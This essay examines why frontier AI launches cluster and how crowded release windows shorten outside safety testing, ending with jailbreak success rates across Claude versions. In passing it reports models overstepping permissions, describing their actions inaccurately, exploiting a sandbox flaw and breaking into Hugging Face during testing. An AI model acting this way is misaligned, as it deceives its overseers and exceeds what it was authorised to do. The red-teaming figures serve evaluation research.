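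Ball was arguing against US government limits on who could use new models. Willison posted the passage on 26 June 2026, eight days after Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported Ball's new job. Ball started on 6 July, according to FAI's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026). He therefore had an interest in the conclusion, but readers can check his argument without trusting him.

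*AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* (Dubach, 2025) discusses an illustrative example from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. A model that costs $100 million to train and brings in $200 million is profitable on its own, even if the company is losing money because it is already paying for the next one. If the $200 million arrived evenly over 20 weeks, and a rival's better model ended sales on a fixed date, launching a week late would reduce revenue by 5%, to $190 million. Profit would fall by 10%, to $90 million, because the training cost would be the same.

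The result depends on the fixed end date. If a model had 20 good weeks whenever it launched, a week's delay would only postpone the income. So Ball's argument is strongest where rivals' progress determines how long a model stays valuable. This seems mostly true at the top of the market, where by July 2026 a model kept first place on one capability ranking for 28 days on average. Dubach adds that if open alternatives close the gap within months, a model may never earn back its training cost.

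But customers switch more slowly than rankings change. Deep News cites a survey by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in which only 46% of OpenAI's business customers used its most powerful model in their live products, compared with 75% of Anthropic's and 76% of Google's. Older models evidently keep earning money, so a week's delay probably costs less than the simple calculation suggests.

Even if Ball is entirely right, his argument explains why labs hurry but not why their launches cluster. If each lab launched as soon as its model was ready and ignored the others, launches would fall close together about as often as chance predicts. They would do so more often only if the value of a launch date depended on what rivals do.

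### Racing to be first

Economists call it pre-emption when a firm moves early to stop a rival from being first. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) analyses how firms choose when to adopt a new technology. Adoption gets cheaper with time, but the first firm to adopt earns more until a rival follows. The paper shows that when there are two firms, the threat of pre-emption leaves both with the same payoff, because the race to be first uses up what the winner would have gained.

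In a simplified example with invented numbers, two AI labs will each have a model ready in week 10. A lab loses 2 points for each week it launches before then, because of bugs, missing features and unfinished tests, and gains 6 points for launching first. A lab that launches in week 10 without being first scores 0.

1. If lab A expects lab B in week 10, A prefers week 9, which scores 6 − 2 = 4.
2. If B foresees this, it prefers week 8, which scores 6 − 4 = 2.
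3. The undercutting stops at week 7, where three weeks of haste cost 6 points, as much as the prize.

A lab that launches in week 7 does no better than one that waits for week 10. It launches three weeks earlier because it fears being second, and users get a less finished and less tested model.

The race also separates the launches. Once A has launched in week 7, B can no longer be first, so it has no reason to launch before week 10. If being first were worth only 1 point, both labs would launch in week 10, because going even one week early would lose them 2 points. Fudenberg and Tirole likewise found that when the gain from pre-empting is small enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms adopt late.

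So in a two-firm race, firms launch early when they strongly want to be first, and simultaneous launches happen when that desire is weak. Fudenberg and Tirole's result about equal payoffs doesn't extend to larger groups, and theorists have since found that in a race among three or more firms, some can end up moving at the same moment under conditions where two firms never would. A 15-minute change like the one on 5 February takes little theory to explain, because it doesn't reduce quality and even a tiny advantage makes it worthwhile.

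### Crowding into the best week

Film studios have a similar problem with release dates. They want the weekends with the biggest audiences but would rather not share them with competing films. *Seasonality and Competition in Time* (Einav, 2002) gives three reasons why the date is one of a distributor's main strategic decisions: demand varies strongly with the season, films have short commercial lives, and distributors don't compete on price.

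In *Not All Rivals Look Alike*, Einav (2010) estimated a model of how competing film distributors choose release dates. He concluded that films cluster too much around big holiday weekends, and that box-office revenue would rise if distributors moved some of those releases by one or two weeks.

The next table shows how this can happen with two labs and two dates. Each lab has a finished model and can launch it this week, when customers are choosing a supplier, or in two weeks, when some have already chosen. The numbers are invented profits, with lab A's listed first.

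| | B launches this week | B waits two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| A launches this week | 6, 6 | 10, 5 |
| A waits two weeks | 5, 10 | 3, 3 |

If B launches this week, A gets 6 by launching too and 5 by waiting. If B waits, A gets 10 by launching and 3 by waiting. So A does better by launching this week, whatever B does, and the same holds for B. The only equilibrium, where neither lab could gain by changing its own date, is for both to launch this week.

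If two labs launch in the same week and each earns 6, they earn 12 in total. They would earn 15 in total if one waited, but the lab that waited would earn only 5, so neither waits.

The equilibrium depends on how much the labs lose by sharing a week. If each got only 4 when both launched this week, a lab that expected its rival to launch would do better to wait and get 5. The game then becomes chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and neither wants to be the one who swerves. Belleflamme (2015) compares film studios' choice of release dates to chicken, using the example of two superhero films set to open on the same day. Some studios announce their dates far in advance in the hope that rivals will give way.

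In chicken there are two stable outcomes, one for each lab that might give way, and nothing in the payoffs decides between them. If the labs keep each other guessing, each launches this week with a probability *p* that makes the other indifferent:

4p + 10(1 − p) = 5p + 3(1 − p)

This gives p = 7/8. The probability that both labs launch this week is then 49/64, or about 77%, although each would have preferred to wait had it known the other would launch too. So labs can often launch in the same week even when they want to avoid each other.

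AI launches differ from film releases in some important ways. Labs do compete on price, as the November cuts show. A customer can try two new models in one afternoon, so launching in the same week as a rival probably hurts a lab less than it hurts a film. And the AI market has no obvious equivalent of a holiday weekend.

Launches can also cluster without a seasonal peak in demand. IPdigIT's *Strategic timing of movie releases* (2015) describes a model of cultural goods in which potential demand shrinks over time and each product has a limited life, much like a frontier model in Ball's account. In one of the two possible outcomes, both producers release immediately.

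### Outside events and common causes

New chips could in principle make several models ready at about the same time. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 systems, according to Kundu in *GPT 5.3 Codex, OpenAI's new agentic coding model, helped create itself*. Another lab that received such systems in the same quarter might finish its next model in the same season. But Google can train on chips of its own design, according to the newsletter *AI Roundup 147*, and the Chinese lab Zhipu trained its February 2026 model GLM-5 entirely on Huawei chips, according to the Turkish local broadcaster Aksu TV (2026). Labs also install new chips over months, so the timing of chip deliveries might help explain why launches fall in the same season, but hardly why they fall in the same week.

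Shared techniques have the same limitation. Google's researchers credited Gemini 3 partly to better pretraining, which surprised people who thought labs had exhausted that stage. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 three weeks later, it also mentioned pretraining among its improvements. Three weeks is too short to copy a pretraining method and train a model with it, so the two labs must have been working on pretraining at the same time. Improvements in the software around a model spread faster because they don't need a new training run. Mihai Criveti, an engineer at IBM, thought much of the progress behind the February launches came from such software improvements.

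Holidays can lead labs to release models in the same week. Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 shortly before the Lunar New Year, which fell on 17 February 2026, and ByteDance and Zhipu released models around the same time. Aksu TV counts seven major models between 14 and 20 February, but the true number is lower because its list includes Claude Opus 4.6, which was released on 5 February. The holiday may explain the timing of the Chinese launches, but it doesn't explain why Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February.

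Quarter ends are easier to rule out. If labs rushed to get launches into the quarter's results, clusters should appear in late March, June, September and December, but none of the launches in the clusters since August 2025 fell in the last two weeks of a quarter. Developer conferences fix launch dates, but each company chooses its own, so they don't push several labs towards the same week unless a rival times its launch to upstage the host, which would be a reaction to a competitor.

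Investors give labs a reason to launch soon after a rival does. Goldman reports that in December 2025 OpenAI was counting on raising another $100 billion, and *AI Roundup 147* describes Anthropic hiring a law firm that same week to prepare for a stock market listing. A company in that position doesn't want to look outdated for long. But labs that are nearly always raising money have this motive all year, so it makes a quick response to a rival more likely without explaining why a particular week is crowded.

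A government can also set the timetable. OpenAI started GPT-5.6 with a limited preview at the US government's request, according to a statement quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *The AI Industry as You Know It Died Today*.

### Is there an agreement on dates?

The coverage of the February and December launches doesn't include the kinds of evidence that might show an agreement, such as a leaked message between labs, an employee's testimony, a regulator's complaint, or a finished model that a lab held back until a date its rivals had accepted. Deep News and Kahn describe companies trying to beat each other. IBM writes that OpenAI and Anthropic were moving "in lockstep", but attributes this to their pursuit of the same business customers. The lack of such evidence is only weak evidence against an agreement, because launch-day reporting would be unlikely to reveal a secret one. Court records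 and regulators' files would be better places to look.

The speed of progress is the subject on which lab leaders have come closest to an open agreement. In September 2026 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which urged labs to give independent evaluators much the same access as their own staff. It also called for shared safety rules and cross-border cooperation on the pace of AI. Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it to varying degrees, and critics called the informal agreement a cartel, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. Neither the essay nor the endorsements set launch dates. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September and Claude Haiku 5.5 on 7 October, and OpenAI and Google also released new products in early October. If the labs had acted on the essay together,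 launches should have become rarer, but November was one of the busiest months so far.

Competition law gives the labs a strong reason not to agree on dates. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibit agreements between competitors that restrict competition. An agreement to delay finished products could well break both laws, because customers would have to wait, and a safety motive wouldn't automatically make it legal. But a lab can lawfully watch its rivals and then choose its own date, because it is acting alone. Courts generally want evidence of an agreement or contact between the companies, not just similar behaviour. The same applies to the matching prices of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

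The possible gains from a pact look modest compared with the legal risks. In the payoff table, two labs that took turns launching alone in the good week would average 7.5 per launch instead of 6, but they would risk fines, lawsuits and, in the US, criminal charges.

Turn-taking would also produce fewer close launches than chance. The slightly even spacing of flagship releases in early 2026 fits this, but ordinary development cycles would produce it too, and labs taking turns would be unlikely to launch within an hour of each other, as they did on 5 February. Labs could conceivably have agreed to launch together to avoid racing to be first, but no reported fact suggests that they did.

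### Launches that waited

A lab may give up a good launch date over safety concerns, which suggests that competition alone does not set the dates. Geo News (2026) reports in *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026, a day before its developer conference, that it had dropped its plan to release the model in October. Rai (2026) notes in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the company has unveiled products at this conference before.

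In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes continued tasks without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and described its actions inaccurately. OpenAI found it more deceptive than its predecessor. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved on "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard. OpenAI faced a trade-off, because a model that persists longer may also be more likely to exceed what the user has authorised.

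The payoff table can account for a decision like this. Suppose lab B's tests go badly, and B expects to lose 4 points in accidents, lawsuits and reputation if it launches anyway. Its payoff from launching this week alongside A falls from 6 to 2, so it prefers to wait and get 5. The pressure to launch is as strong as before, but the expected loss from a bad launch outweighs it.

Safety may not have been OpenAI's only motive. The company was already under scrutiny for incidents involving its experimental models, and a public delay could make it look cautious. Still, goodwill seems a weak reason to tell the public, just before a developer conference, that a new model is more deceptive than the last one.

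Labs have also delayed other launches for safety work. Rambler's *OpenAI снова отложила выпуск своей открытой модели ИИ* reports that Altman postponed OpenAI's open-weight model indefinitely in July 2025 for more safety checks, on the grounds that the company could not take it back once people had downloaded it. Google released Gemini 3 Deep Think to subscribers in December 2025 after delays for safety evaluations, according to *AI Roundup 147*. Rediff's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Launch Advanced AI; Astra Sparks Monitoring Concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's release by several weeks to build and test stronger protections.

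Delays don't necessarily reduce clustering. Deep Think came out between Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, and GPT-6 Astra came out two days after Claude Fable 5.1. After shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI launched its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, within the same ten days as launches from Anthropic and Google. If each of the other two labs launches every 30 days on average, a launch moved to a random new date has a 49% chance of landing within five days of one of theirs.

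## What does a crowded release window do to testing before launch?

When a lab brings a launch forward by a week, its outside testers can lose that week, because they have to finish before the model is released. Many have had only about a week to begin with. When several labs launch close together, testers who work with more than one also have to divide their time.

### How long outside testers have had

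Labs often don't publish how long outside testers had access to a model before release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the figures that labs and testers have disclosed. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it, so individual figures could be wrong, but most entries quote a system card or the tester's own report. The table below adds GPT-6.2 Astra, from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), and Claude Mythos 5.1, from eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. AISI is the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research studies whether models deceive their developers, and SecureBio tests models for biological risks.

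| Model and launch | Tester | Time with the model before launch | Working days, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | 5 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week | 5 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI, Apollo | Less than a week | 5 at most |
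| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | 3 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | AISI | None | 0 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | SecureBio | 19 days | 15 |

These figures measure slightly different things. METR got GPT-5 four weeks before its release and spent about three of them on the evaluation. For o3 and o4-mini, released in April 2025, OpenAI's system card lists 15 days of work by METR, while METR reports three weeks. Testers may also spend only part of their time attacking the model. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, had Opus 4.5 for a week and spent at least two or three days of it red-teaming.

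AISI had tested Mythos 5 but got no access to Mythos 5.1 before release. Anthropic had paused some external cybersecurity evaluations after an incident during testing, and that pause may be part of the reason, but eWeek treats the change as unexplained. Other outsiders did test the model, and Anthropic reports that a partner saw it exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside the sandbox.

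Two documents give a standard length for such tests. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, treats at least 20 business days (four weeks) as appropriate for most of the large-scale risks it covers. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, describes the same period as often necessary for "substantially novel systems". No tester in the table spent that long. The tests of GPT-5 and GPT-6.2 Astra each took 15 days, three-quarters of that period, and AISI spent three days on Opus 4.6, or 15%. AEF-1's wording allows a shorter test for a point release, which GPT-6.2 Astra arguably is.

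According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), testers with three weeks or less can usually run existing benchmarks and basic red-teaming, which find the obvious weaknesses. They rarely have time to design new methods, adapt old ones to the model or repeat tests that failed for technical reasons. With 20 business days or more, they can build tests for the particular model and run them often enough to get reliable statistics.

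A short testing period can also leave a tester with nothing to report. Apollo received a first snapshot of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, and the model launched on 5 February. Apollo expected the necessary experiments to take a long time to develop, and decided not to give a formal assessment.

Even 20 business days is short compared with the time it takes to build a hard test. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, but GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. Testers therefore have to build their hardest tests months before they see the model, and may find on the first day that they are too easy.

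### What testers told Axios

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) reported that some testers were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. The table doesn't show a steady decline. METR had about five working days with o1-preview in 2024, and SecureBio had 15 with GPT-6.2 Astra two years later. But the table includes only disclosed testing periods, so the testers could well be right about the others.

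Even while testers have access, they often share one API endpoint (the address to which their software sends requests), and the lab caps how much they can use it. These caps matter most for long tests of agents. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took about 15 hours. Twelve such runs would take about 15 hours in parallel, but seven and a half days if the cap forced testers to do them one at a time. AISI had only eight days of access to Opus 4.5.

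Testers also told Axios that larger tests are becoming too expensive to run. Costs vary a good deal, though, and the median run on Zero Energy cost only $168 in tokens. Building a test can cost far more than running one. Chris Canal, who heads the testing company EquiStamp, wanted unpublished software vulnerabilities for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark. Each can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments.

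Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributes the short testing periods, the limited access and the cost all to labs giving access voluntarily, which means testers have to stay on good terms with them. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's public account of the testing. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) also describes an imbalance of power between labs and evaluators. Testers who depend on a lab's goodwill can hardly insist on two more weeks when a rival lab has just launched.

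### Three models and one team

The same few organisations test models from several labs. Help Net Security reported that AISI and METR both tested Mythos 5.2 before release. METR also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers that model and two later ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes evaluations by AISI and Apollo, which also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for Anthropic. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* (2026) reports that CAISI has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI.

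Suppose a team can test one model at a time and wants 20 working days for each. If three labs give it access on the same day and all launch 20 working days later, the team has about 6.7 working days per model.

Most of that loss comes from the number of launches, however, and would remain if the labs spread them out. Three labs that each launch every 30 days produce a launch every ten days on average, which leaves the team about 7.1 working days per model even when the launches are perfectly spaced. Clustering costs more when access is short:

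| Access that each lab gives before launch | Time per model, launches ten days apart | Time per model, all three on one day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 working days | 7.1 days | 6.7 days |
| 10 working days | 7.1 days | 3.3 days |
| 5 working days | 5 days | 1.7 days |

With five days of access, which is close to what many testers have had, a simultaneous launch cuts the time per model by two-thirds, because the team has nothing to test for weeks and then gets three models at once. With 20 days of access, it could start early and use some of those idle weeks. Clustering also takes away more testing time when labs release less often. If each lab launched every 60 days and gave 20 working days of access, the team would have 14.3 working days per model with even spacing and 6.7 in a cluster.

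A ten-day cluster leaves more time for testing than a same-day one. In November 2026 the launches fell on the 9th, 10th and 17th. If each lab had given the team access for the five working days before its launch, the team would have had six days to split between Anthropic's and Google's models, three for each, and five full days for OpenAI's.

Each model also takes time to set up. OpenAI gave METR a guide to configuring the software that runs GPT-5.6 Sol as a coding agent, and another lab's model will need different software. If set-up takes two days per model, a team with 20 days has 18 left to test one model, or 14 left to test three, which is about 4.7 days each.

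The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because automated tests can run on three models at once, and each lab's usage cap applies only to its own model. The team mainly has to divide the human work, such as reading transcripts and thinking of new attacks. AI agents can take over some of this, but not reliably yet. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes outside researchers' investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site during a test. The researchers had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

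Clustering could hurt testing in these ways, but there is no direct evidence that it has. The testers who spoke to Axios blamed the general pace, the cost of computing power and their dependence on the labs, and didn't mention clustered launches. The pace has risen, which could shorten tests even if launches never coincided.

The disclosed testing periods don't show whether crowded release windows affect testing either. GPT-5 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the longest tests in the table, and both launched in crowded weeks, but so did Opus 4.6, which AISI had for only three working days. To isolate the effect of clustering, a researcher would need a tester's own records of the hours it spent on each model and the requests it turned down. The researcher would then have to compare months with about the same number of releases, some with the releases clustered and some with them spread out.

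### When the tested version changes before launch

A drawback of longer access, Charnock and colleagues point out, is that a model may change a good deal over 20 business days, so testers who start early may study something unlike the model that ships. METR had access to an earlier snapshot of GPT-4.5 for seven days, and AISI had access to an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did have access to the final snapshot of GPT-5.6 Sol.

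GPT-6.2 Astra changed while SecureBio was testing it. SecureBio got access on 26 October 2026, sent OpenAI preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated launch candidates on 6 November. All the variants had the same underlying checkpoint but different safeguards. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before launch.

In one test, SecureBio asks the model to help get around the screening that DNA-synthesis companies apply to orders. With the separate biology filters switched off, the first variant refused 2.1% of these requests, while earlier OpenAI models had refused 100% before release. SecureBio reported the problem, and the updated variant refused 100%. In the variants with full production safeguards, the filters blocked every request throughout.

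A tester who finished on 30 October would have reported a serious safety regression that one who started on 6 November would not have seen. A tester with access only to the full product, including its filters, would have missed the weakness whenever they tested. It still mattered, because an attacker might get past the filters, and OpenAI can switch them off for trusted customers.

The dates also show why a week of testing is often too short. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described evaluation to NPR as a cycle of testing, fixing and testing again. SecureBio needed four days to find and report the problem, and OpenAI took another week to supply the updated variant. If SecureBio's access had lasted eight days, as it did for GPT-5.5, it would have ended on 2 November and nobody outside OpenAI would have checked the fix.

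OpenAI made other late changes to refusals. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company as saying it adjusted which high-risk requests both models refuse after "observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". Any jailbreak tests done before that adjustment were run on an older version of the models.

The sensible compromise is probably to do most of the testing on an early version and keep the last few days for repeating the most important tests on the final one. That takes more of the testers' time, which is scarcer in a crowded window.

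Testers can't easily catch up after launch, even though the version is then final. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Some organisations also withheld their private test questions because Anthropic would keep every prompt for 30 days. The public often has to wait for the results of tests done before launch. AISI published its results on 1 December and SecureBio its summary on 2 December, both about two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale.

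### Testing during training and inside the lab

If testers start during training, a rival's launch date matters less to them. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo, gives a stronger reason to start early. A model that works against its developers can do harm during training or internal testing, so a check just before public release comes too late. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, happened during testing.

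In September 2026 OpenAI agreed to let outside groups assess models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms of access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). OpenAI published the terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November, the day before GPT-6.2 Astra launched. Embedded assessors work inside the company for weeks or months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months there, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of post-training in which the model learns from rewards. Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models, will monitor training runs.

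The assessors can see much that outside testers normally can't. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a list that includes checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) says that OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but can't ask it to remove a finding for being unfavourable.

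But Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, and several researchers think OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors fall well short of that. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI must approve those employees in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that no standards for these assessments exist yet. It expects to deepen access over time.

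For jailbreak testing, these limits matter less than what the assessments cover. The four groups mostly study whether models act against their developers' wishes during training and internal use. This work is important, and a week before launch is a poor time to start it. But it doesn't show how well the finished product resists a determined user, so someone still has to test that shortly before launch.

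Embedding testers in one lab also makes them unavailable to others. In four months, or about 87 working days, Apollo's six people could otherwise have done four 20-day evaluations for other labs. Embedding also takes up the host lab's staff time and risks leaking its trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues think that on-site work, temporary accounts and a single contact person can keep both problems manageable, as they do in other industries.

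### Government access and staged release

In an order of 2 June 2026, the US government asked developers to give it access to certain models "up to 30 days" before other trusted partners get them. The arrangement is voluntary and applies to models with strong cybersecurity abilities, which the government measures with a classified benchmark (R&D World, 2026). A developer that gave the full 30 days, or about 21 working days, would meet the 20-day standard, at least for government testers. If three models arrived together, a team that tests one at a time would have about seven working days for each.

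*U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* argues that compulsory government tests would slow American developers and put them at a disadvantage to foreign rivals. Adding the whole 30 days to the schedule would delay a release by about as long as Anthropic's average gap between flagships in early 2026. But the government can test while the lab does its own final checks, so the real delay could be much shorter. Testing in parallel becomes harder the later a lab makes its last changes, because the government would then be testing an outdated version.

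In a staged release, selected customers get the model first, as happened with GPT-5.6 and Mythos Preview. GovAI lists GPT-5.5 Cyber and the life-sciences model GPT-Rosalind as further examples from 2026. The early users of Mythos Preview found software flaws before attackers could use the model. R&D World reports that Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, and that about 50 partners together found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities.

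Such a release gives defenders time, but it isn't a red-team test of the public product. The partners are trusted, so they have little reason to try to get around the model's refusals. They may also use a version with looser safeguards than the public will get. Organisations outside the programme stay unprotected for longer, and the lab earns less in the meantime.

### The Oracle's Gambit

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to work out how long a head start defenders should get. The lab first commits to a number of weeks, *W*, during which only defenders have the new model. A defender and an attacker then race to patch or exploit the same software flaws. The defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or can work backwards from the patch once it ships. Each side can attempt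 one step a week, and a better model makes each attempt more likely to succeed.

If a step succeeds with probability κ in any given week, it takes 1/κ weeks on average. The paper's estimates for Mythos Preview are 0.31 for finding a flaw, 0.26 for writing an exploit, 0.31 for writing a patch and 0.37 for testing it. Shipping takes one week. If both sides have Mythos Preview, the expected times are:

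Attacker: 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7.1 weeks

Defender: 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 ≈ 10.2 weeks

The attacker is ready first, even though each of the defender's steps is at least as likely to succeed, because the defender has more of them. The same sums for other combinations, leaving aside exploits that the attacker derives from a patch, show what a head start changes:

| Who has which model | Attacker has an exploit | Defender ships a patch |
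|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender has Mythos Preview | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

The defender comes out ahead only with the head start. If both sides get the better model, both work faster, but the attacker gains more. Some users also remain at risk after a patch ships, since the analysis assumes it takes another nine weeks for everyone to install it.

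The lab's payoff is the defender's welfare minus the cost of waiting:

U = defender's welfare − *c* × *W*

Welfare is negative because it counts damage, and one unit is the damage an exploit does in a week when nobody has installed the patch. With two flaws and a loss to the lab of 0.05 units for each week it waits (*c*), the best head start is 24 weeks. Compared with an immediate public release, this raises welfare by 3.48 units, but the lab loses 1.2 by waiting, so the net gain is 2.28. The attack frequency falls from 0.34 to 0.27. If the lab lost more than about 0.145 units a week, a 24-week head start would be worse than none, though a shorter one might still be better than none.

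Landolt and colleagues varied the estimated abilities at random and found that some head start was best in 80% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair of models. The best length is much less certain. With one flaw instead of two, it falls to 12 weeks. The waiting cost is an assumption, and the estimates of κ come from five simulated security experts, all running on GPT-5.1, who judged benchmark results. In their model, the defender also sees everything the attacker does, and the attacker wants only to cause damage. Landolt and colleagues argue that these two simplifications don't affect the case for a head start.

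It seems more doubtful that a lab would count the defender's losses as its own. The lab doesn't pay for most of the damage, so it will probably choose a shorter head start than is best for society, as Landolt and colleagues acknowledge. Anthropic launched Fable 5, the public version, about two months after it restricted Mythos Preview to partners, compared with the 24-week head start in their model.

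The model also leaves out rival labs, which matter most in a crowded release window. The head start works only while the attacker is limited to an older model. If another lab publicly releases an equally good one in week 2, the attacker can use that instead. The lab that waited until week 24 would hold its model back for 22 more weeks and protect hardly anyone by doing so. Staged release therefore works best when rival labs also hold back their strongest models, or are well behind.

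### Spacing the launches

Labs could also launch further apart. A lab could wait until its preferred tester was free, without agreeing on dates with its rivals, though it would lose some sales.

Spacing out launches would only slightly reduce the testing staff needed at the present pace. If three labs each launch a model every 30 days, giving each model 20 working days of testing takes 60 working days a month. A month has about 21 working days, so the labs need 2.8 full-time teams if they space their launches perfectly and three if they all launch on one day. Spacing helps much more when testers get access for only a week, but longer access would solve that problem without moving any launches.

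Saving the long tests for the models that need them may be more useful. Charnock and colleagues suggest that basic access might be enough for a minor update, with deeper access for a large jump in ability. A law or company policy may not allow the lighter test, however, and it is hard to know beforehand which updates are minor. GPT-6.2 Astra was a point release, and SecureBio found no clear jump in its biological abilities, yet the first variant had lost nearly all of its own refusals on the DNA-screening test.

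## Do red-team results carry over to the next version?

A red-team result is a poor guide to how well the next version of a model will resist attacks. In the most direct comparison so far, the attack success rate tripled between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, a point release less than three months later. Over longer periods, some models' defences have improved a great deal, mainly against well-known attacks and in heavily defended subjects such as biology. Old attacks are still useful for checking that a new version has fixed known weaknesses, but not for measuring how many others it has.

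### A point release that became easier to jailbreak

Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* covers Fable 5, its successor Fable 5.1, and Opus 4.8. Franco ran two of the attacks, tree search and one-shot persuasion, on all three models with the same 7,826 harmful requests, for a total of 15,652 attempts per model. The judging panel and its four-vote threshold were also the same.

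| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, both attacks together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| ASR, tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| ASR, one-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Attempts that got any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, counting only attempts with a reply | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, counting only attempts with a reply | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

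The overall rate halved from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, then tripled from Fable 5 to its direct successor. Only the second change is between successive versions, because Opus and Fable are separate lines in Anthropic's range.

Persuasion accounts for about two-thirds of the increase in confirmed jailbreaks from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. Jailbreaks by persuasion rose from 33 to 597, while those by tree search rose from 393 to 685. Persuasion, which takes fewer resources than tree search, hardly ever worked on Fable 5 but did almost as well as the search on Fable 5.1.

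The three models are weak in different places. These rates, worked out from Franco's counts, combine both attacks:

| Type of request | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal and economic | 8.2% | 1.7% | 13.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 9.2% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Information and politics | 3.5% | 3.8% | 7.2% |
| Child safety | 10.8% | 5.2% | 5.0% |

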